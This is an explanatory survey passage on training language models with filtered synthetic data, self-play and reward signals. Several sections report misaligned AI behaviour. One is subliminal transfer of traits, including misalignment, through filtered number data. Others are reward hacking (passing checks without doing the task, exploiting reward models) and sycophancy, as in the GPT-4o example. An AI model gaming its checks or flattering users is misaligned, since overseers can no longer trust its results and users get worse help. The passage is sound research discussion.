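Repeated retraining on filtered output pulls a model towards its judge's beliefs, as Yi and colleagues proved for linear regression. In their setting, the model estimates the parameters θ that relate inputs x to outputs y. The verifier has its own estimate, θ_c, and accepts an example if

|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

Here r sets how strict the verifier is, and σ_c allows for noise. The verifier outputs only yes or no, so the model never receives θ_c.

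In the simplest case, x is always 1 and the model just estimates an average. Suppose the true average is 2.0, but a small real sample gives the model an estimate of 1.6. It generates values around 1.6 with a standard deviation of 1. The verifier believes the average is 2.1 and accepts anything between 1.1 and 3.1. This cuts off more low values than high ones, so the accepted values average 1.96. With plenty of samples, the next rounds go like this:

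| Round | Model's estimate | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.96 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 2.06 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 2.09 | 0.09 |
| Limit | 2.10 | 0.10 |

The first round removes most of the error, and later rounds bring some of it back. If the model had started above 2.1, its error would have fallen steadily and levelled off at 0.10. Without a filter, the estimate would drift only with sampling noise.

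Yi and colleagues also show that the model's expected squared distance from the verifier's belief shrinks by at least a constant factor each round, apart from sampling noise, which vanishes if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change what the model converges to.

In their experiment with handwritten digits, the verifier kept the 10% of new images of each digit that looked most real. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when generated images resemble real ones more closely. After 40 rounds, the best of the generators that started from 500 real images reached 21.17, close to the 17.56 of one trained on all 60,000.

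However, the strongest verifier had trained on all 60,000 images, so the generator had indirect access to far more than 500. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, the generator's improvement stopped early or reversed.

### When one filtered round helps

A verifier may not help much even if it has access to the true answers. In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) analyse a verifier that accepts any answer within a distance δ of the true one. They find that the benefit depends on how δ compares with the random variation in the model's answers, which plays a similar role to a language model's temperature.

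Suppose the same model estimates 1.6 when the truth is 2.0, and the verifier accepts values between 1.5 and 2.5. If the model's answers have a standard deviation of 1, only 36% pass, but they average 1.97. If the standard deviation is 0.1, 84% pass, but they average 1.63, so training on them would barely improve the model's estimate.

When the model updates all its parameters and its answers vary by more than its original error, the squared error it inherits from before filtering falls roughly in proportion to

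(δ / standard deviation of the answers)⁴

Halving δ would therefore cut this error by a factor of about 16. But a stricter filter accepts fewer examples. If training updates only some of the parameters, errors in the frozen ones affect which examples pass and add noise to the update. Sheen and Zhou show that, in this case, tightening the filter can reduce the total error at first and later increase it; too much random variation also increases it.

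### Traits that a filter can miss

A filter might remove every wrong or offensive example and still let through something the developer doesn't want. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pass on a preference through data that never mentions it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic design:

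1. A prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. The teacher continues thousands of sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes any response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A student trains on the remaining sequences without seeing the prompt about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

In some cases, the student chose cats much more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found that filtered data could also transmit more worrying traits, including misalignment.

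Their theory explains why this should happen when teacher and student start from the same model. Suppose the teacher's parameters have since changed by a small amount t. Its outputs then differ from the student's by about Jt, where J records how much each output responds to each parameter. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

s = η JᵀJt

where η is the size of the step. The product s·t equals η‖Jt‖², which can't be negative. So imitating the teacher on any inputs, even numbers, never moves the student's parameters away from the teacher's, and usually moves them closer. As *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out, this argument covers only a single step. It also doesn't apply to models with different starting parameters, and Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between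 such models.

Later studies disagree about how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters, and not when they trained the whole model. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. The rate before training was 8.9%.

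*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find transfer when all the parameters of Pythia, a small model, were trained. It also found much weaker transfer between models with different starting parameters. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did, compared with 19% when both the starting parameters and the order of the pretraining data differed. Among the students that exceeded every control, the median increase was 35.3 percentage points in the first case and 0.8 in the second. Sharing starting parameters therefore seems to help a lot but not to be strictly necessary. The main evidence comes from small models and harmless preferences, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often followed long training that also damaged their language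 ability.

The signal may be simple in some models. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that appeared equally often, which removed any pattern in their order. In Pythia, 40 to 92% of the transfer remained, but in another family of models only 5 to 36% did. In earlier experiments on larger models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect.

The risk is probably greatest when a developer trains a model on output from another version of the same model, as in many self-improvement methods. Removing suspicious text may not help, because each example can look harmless. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) instead looks for the trait in the student's parameters. When students train on different datasets from one teacher, most of the change in their parameters varies in size between datasets, but the small part that carries the trait is nearly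 identical.

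## What the cases share, where they differ, and the dispute over human data

The table sets the nine cases side by side.

| Case | Tasks | Attempts | Judge | What stops improvement | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Zero | Positions from its own games | The policy, with search | The rules of Go | Network size and computing power | Blind spots that a copy never exposes |
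| InstructGPT | Customers and contractors | The policy | A reward model fitted to people's rankings | What people notice, and the KL penalty | Hedging, and answers that only look right |
| Gao and colleagues' policies | Human-written prompts | The policy | A small proxy reward model | The proxy's errors | Over-optimisation |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Mostly human-written problems | The policy | Answer keys and tests | Problems it never solves | Passing the check without doing the task |
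| AlphaProof | Human problems that a model translated | The policy, with search | Lean | Proofs beyond the reach of its search | Proving a mistranslated statement |
| Absolute Zero | The model itself | The policy | Python | Tasks that stop getting richer | Trivial tasks |
| Self-Rewarding Language Models | A separate chat model | The policy | The policy itself | Errors it can't recognise | Longer answers that score better |
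| OPT-125m | Wikipedia passages | The previous model | None | There is no selection to improve it | Model collapse |
| Phi-4 | Human text as seeds | Mostly its teacher, GPT-4o | Votes, tests and filters | The seeds, the teacher and the filters | Weak factual knowledge |

The only case without a judge was also the only one that did not improve. In most of the others, the typical failure involves something the judge doesn't check, such as the reasoning behind R1-Zero's answers or the translation of AlphaProof's problems. Human text contributed to every case except AlphaGo Zero. Even Absolute Zero, which needed no human-written tasks, started from a model pretrained on human text.

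### How a model can learn from data it made itself

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses AlphaZero to show why it is misleading to think that a model can't learn anything from its own output. Information theory appears to support that view because, under the data processing inequality, processing data can't add information about whatever the data describes.

Kolmogorov complexity, a standard measure of information, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. AlphaZero's game rules and training algorithm are short, so by this measure its trained network contains little more information than the program that trained it. Yet the network is large and plays at a superhuman level.

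The measure ignores how long the program takes to run. The rules of Go fit on a page and determine the best move in every position. Someone with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from AlphaGo Zero's games, because they could already work out every possible game from the rules. But by the rough count in the Dwarkesh Podcast's study cards, there are 361^300 sequences of moves, a number with 768 digits. AlphaGo Zero's first run could explore only a tiny fraction of them, so its results are new to a learner with limited computing power.

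Finzi and colleagues give another example, Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off under a few fixed rules. Some patterns of cells travel across the grid and interact in predictable ways. An observer with unlimited computing power could simulate every cell without using these patterns, but an observer with limited computing power does better by learning which kinds of pattern exist and how they behave, although nobody wrote them into the rules. To measure this kind of learnable structure, Finzi and colleagues introduced epiplexity, which Liu and colleagues applied to self-play.

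Training can give a model new information about the world, or it can use computation to make existing information usable. One test is whether a big enough computer could have worked out the result from what the model already had. It could have worked out a winning line in Go, a proof in Lean or the output of a Python program, but not which summary a contractor would prefer or whether a new drug is safe.

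R1-Zero's answer keys fall somewhere in between. A big enough computer could derive most of the mathematical answers, but the model couldn't yet do so reliably, so the keys gave it new information.

This distinction explains why self-play worked so well in Go. The rules define everything that matters to a game, so a player can keep improving through computation alone. In medicine, a model could analyze the existing evidence for years and still be unable to establish the result of a trial that nobody has run.

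### One bit for an answer, a target for every move

The cases also differ in how much information each signal carries:

| Signal | What it covers | Information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next token in pretraining | One token | At most about 16 bits, and about 3 late in training |
| Pass or fail | One whole answer | At most 1 bit |
| Human comparison | Two whole answers | At most 1 bit |
| Ranking of nine answers | Nine whole answers | At most 18.5 bits |
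| Tree search | One move | A target probability for every possible move |

A pass-or-fail result gives a full bit of information only when the model succeeds half the time. Human comparisons usually give less than a bit because people disagree. InstructGPT's contractors agreed on 73% of comparisons. If their disagreement was spread evenly over the pairs, one contractor's choice gave only about 0.16 bits of information about another's.

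The figures for pretraining come from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). If a model writes 10,000 tokens and then learns only whether it passed, it gets at most 0.0001 bits of information per token, about 30,000 times less than late in pretraining. On tasks that take a million tokens, it gets about 3 million times less.

The signal is even weaker when success is rare. A model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts gets about 0.0002 bits from each. Dwarkesh Patel argues on the Dwarkesh Podcast website that raising the success rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes about as much computation as raising it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If so, reinforcement learning uses most of its computation while success is still rare and the model learns least from each attempt.

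These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and some bits are more valuable than others. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth very little. Reinforcement learning can produce large gains in as few as ten steps. Beren Millidge's blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that this is possible because every bit concerns success at the task, while most of what a model learns from predicting text is unrelated to it. A few bits are enough because the pretrained model is already close to doing the task well, but they would not be enough to teach it language.

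This fits the evidence that InstructGPT and R1-Zero mostly made better use of abilities they already had. The post is less convincing when it uses the same idea to explain why fine-tuning a model on its own successes works less well than reinforcement learning. The two methods push the successful answers in nearly the same direction. A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning discards the failures.

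Tree search gives far more detailed guidance. In the earlier example with two moves, learning the search's preference would lower the loss by 0.70, or about 1 bit. That is as much information as the result of an entire game between evenly matched players, and a game has a couple of hundred positions. The search produces each target by running 1,600 simulations, without adding any information about the world.

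Eric Jang, the researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, found by accident that his program stopped improving when it used search to choose its moves but trained only on the winning side's moves. In his 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he says this version reached the point of winning about half its games against KataGo, then stayed there for weeks.

Jang illustrates the problem with an example in which two equal players play 100 games of 300 moves each, and one wins a single extra game because of one unusually good move. Copying the winners gives the network 15,000 moves to imitate, only one of which improves its play. More games help, but slowly, because a player who truly wins 51% of the time needs about 10,000 games before their win rate is two standard deviations above chance.

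### Why tree search has not carried over to language models

Reinforcement learning for language models has a similar difficulty, because GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. DeepSeek tried tree search while developing R1 but couldn't make it work well. Jang and Patel discuss two likely reasons.

The first is breadth: a line of reasoning, unlike a game of Go, can continue in a practically unlimited number of ways. AlphaGo Zero's search relies on visit counts, but a language model would almost never write the same continuation twice, so nearly every count would be 0 or 1 and of little use as a guide.

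The second is depth. In Go, the network's value estimate v lets the search stop long before the end of the game. Predicting whether a half-written program or argument will succeed is much harder. Even in Go, search makes play worse if v is wrong. Jang gives the example of programs that always resign early and so get worse at evaluating late positions. He suggests making them play 10% of games to the end.

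He also suspects that AlphaGo's search rule would be too greedy for language, choosing thoughts that are obviously correct but don't help solve the problem.

AlphaProof shows that tree search can work on text when a program checks every step. Jang likewise expects search to suit mathematics better than tasks such as business negotiation.

Reasoning models do something a little like search when they write "wait" and try another approach. But this happens within a single answer and doesn't produce a separate training target for each step. Jang, who says he isn't a specialist in reasoning models, thinks "the jury is still out" and that looking ahead may return in another form.

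Better moves can also come from methods other than tree search, which is hard to use in the video game StarCraft II because a program can't easily simulate every possible future. Jang describes one such method, neural fictitious self-play, which he says DeepMind's AlphaStar used. It trains one policy to beat a single fixed opponent, then uses that policy's moves as targets for the main policy. Like tree search, this gives a target for every move, but it requires an environment in which the first policy can play games and be trained on the results.

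### The argument that human data holds models back

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who helped found modern reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human data limits AI in two ways.

One limit comes from imitating human data. Silver and Sutton expect models to use up most of the high-quality human data soon, and no existing text contains discoveries that nobody has made. They suggest that a model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, while one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago might use Newton's physics. People moved beyond these ideas by doing experiments and observing the results, so Silver and Sutton want AI agents to learn mainly from their own interactions with the world.

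The other limit comes from human judges. An expert who rates health advice before anyone has followed it can only guess at its effects. A policy trained on such ratings can't discover strategies that the expert undervalues. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences, such as exam results, resting heart rate or the strength of a new material. People can still provide such rewards, for example by reporting how a cake tasted instead of rating the recipe.

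Sutton goes further. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that he and Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent must keep updating what it has learned. Phi-4 is good evidence that synthetic data is useful now, but it doesn't refute their argument, which is about the limits of what a model can learn from such data.

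Silver left DeepMind and now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. It raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in April 2026, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission* (Google Cloud and Ineffable Intelligence, 2026) calls the planned system a "superlearner". Investors take the idea seriously, but their funding isn't evidence that it works.

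The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made a narrower criticism in 2024. In *RLHF is just barely RL*, he imagined training AlphaGo with human feedback. People would be shown pairs of board positions and choose the one they liked better. After perhaps 100,000 comparisons, a reward model would imitate this "vibe check", and the policy would learn to reach positions that scored well. Karpathy thought this would work much worse than rewarding wins, because the reward model's score is only a proxy for winning and the policy would learn to exploit the model. Gao and colleagues' experiments support his point about exploitation.

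### The argument that models need it

Patel (2025), in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, replies that imitation and reinforcement learning form a continuum, and that pretraining on human text gives later learning a useful starting point. Both sides have compared human data to fossil fuel. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*, Silver says human data was an excellent shortcut and systems that learn for themselves are the renewable alternative. Patel emphasizes that people had to go through a fossil fuel stage first.

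A simple calculation supports Patel. A language model with random parameters that chooses among 100,000 tokens would write a particular ten-token answer about once in 10^50 attempts, so a verifier would almost never have anything to reward. Go doesn't have this problem because one player wins even when both play randomly, which gives the learner a useful signal from the start.

Starting with human examples also doesn't have to limit the result. AlphaGo Master and AlphaProof both did so, and an exact judge could then reward improvements on what people had done. Silver and Sutton's argument is therefore stronger against relying on human judges than against training on human text.

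A system trained on human judgements can improve only as far as people can recognise what is better, which may be well beyond what they can do themselves, as with Hopper's backflips.

The other main reply is that many aims have no exact test. Karpathy acknowledged this in the same argument, asking how anyone could give an objective reward for summarising an article (quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog). RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* gives the example of explaining opportunity cost in economics, which someone has to judge for clarity, accuracy and completeness. If a student later sits an exam, the result may help measure the explanation's consequences, but it arrives late and reflects only part of what makes an explanation good.

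Karpathy also wrote that nobody had convincingly shown "actual RL" on a language model in an open domain at scale. R1-Zero soon showed that it could work on problems with checkable answers, but this didn't solve the problem of summaries, where the reward still comes from a person or a model. Karpathy later became doubtful about reinforcement learning itself, according to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning*. On Patel's podcast, he compared learning from a single final reward to sucking supervision through a straw.

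The two sides disagree more about where current methods will lead than about the methods themselves. Silver and Sutton propose to build on today's models, and their critics accept that models should learn from experience. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* notes that many researchers at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI still expect language models to advance much further. Nobody has yet shown that a system can become broadly capable without human text.

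### What an exact judge leaves open

The rules of Go determine exactly who won, but not whether a player should try to win. A parent teaching a child, for example, might prefer a close game. With any exact measurement, someone still has to decide whether it matters and how much.

Silver and Sutton suggest that a user who wants to get fitter could have a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. Suppose one plan adds 2,000 steps a day but costs half an hour of sleep, and another adds 500 steps and half an hour of sleep. Let the reward be

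thousands of extra steps + w × extra hours of sleep

When w is 1, the first plan scores 1.5 and the second scores 1.0. When w is 3, the first scores 0.5 and the second scores 2.0. The measurements are exact in both cases, but the better plan depends on w, which no sensor can measure. Exact measurements can also fail to reflect the goal. For example, someone could raise a step count by shaking the device instead of walking.

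Silver and Sutton are aware of this and propose that a neural network choose and combine the measurements to suit the user's goal, and that the user's feedback adjust the network over time. For instance, if an agent started maximising paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

Silver and Sutton's proposal brings human judgement back at the top level, along with some of its weaknesses. An agent could learn to please the user instead of helping, as GPT-4o did. Feedback given after the consequences are clear should be more reliable than a rating given right after reading an answer. But it can correct a bad reward only if people notice the problem in time and can still intervene. Silver and Sutton warn that, by default, people will have fewer chances to intervene when agents pursue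 long-term goals.

### How developers combine the signals

Current language models usually learn from several of these signals in turn:

1. **Pretraining** gives the model language, facts and a wide range of partly developed skills.
2. **Mid-training** continues next-token prediction on data closer to the intended tasks, such as examples of agents using software. Millidge's post explains that this raises the success rate enough for reinforcement learning to begin.
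3. **Instruction fine-tuning** teaches the model to answer requests.
4. **Reinforcement learning and preference training** use verifiers where they exist, and human comparisons or model judges elsewhere.

Synthetic data can enter at any of the first three stages, and developers may repeat or merge stages. The RLHF Book lecture *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* argues for keeping human preferences in the mixture because many aims are easy for people to judge but hard to write down as an exact reward. DeepSeek, for example, trained R1 with both exact rewards and rewards based on human preferences.

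Combining rewards requires choosing how much weight to give each one. Suppose an answer earns 1 for being correct, plus a style score between 0 and 1 multiplied by a weight. If the weight is above 1.25, a wrong answer with a perfect style score beats a correct answer with a style score of 0.2. According to OpenAI, new rewards weakened an older one in the GPT-4o update.

The mixture also affects which abilities improve. In pretraining, a model learns about thousands of subjects its developers never had in mind, while reinforcement learning covers the tasks they choose. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's article therefore predicts that, as developers spend more on reinforcement learning, gains on the tasks they train for will less often come with gains elsewhere. It cites DeepMind's early game-playing systems, in which learning one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another.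 The effect may be weaker in language models, which start with much broader knowledge than those systems.
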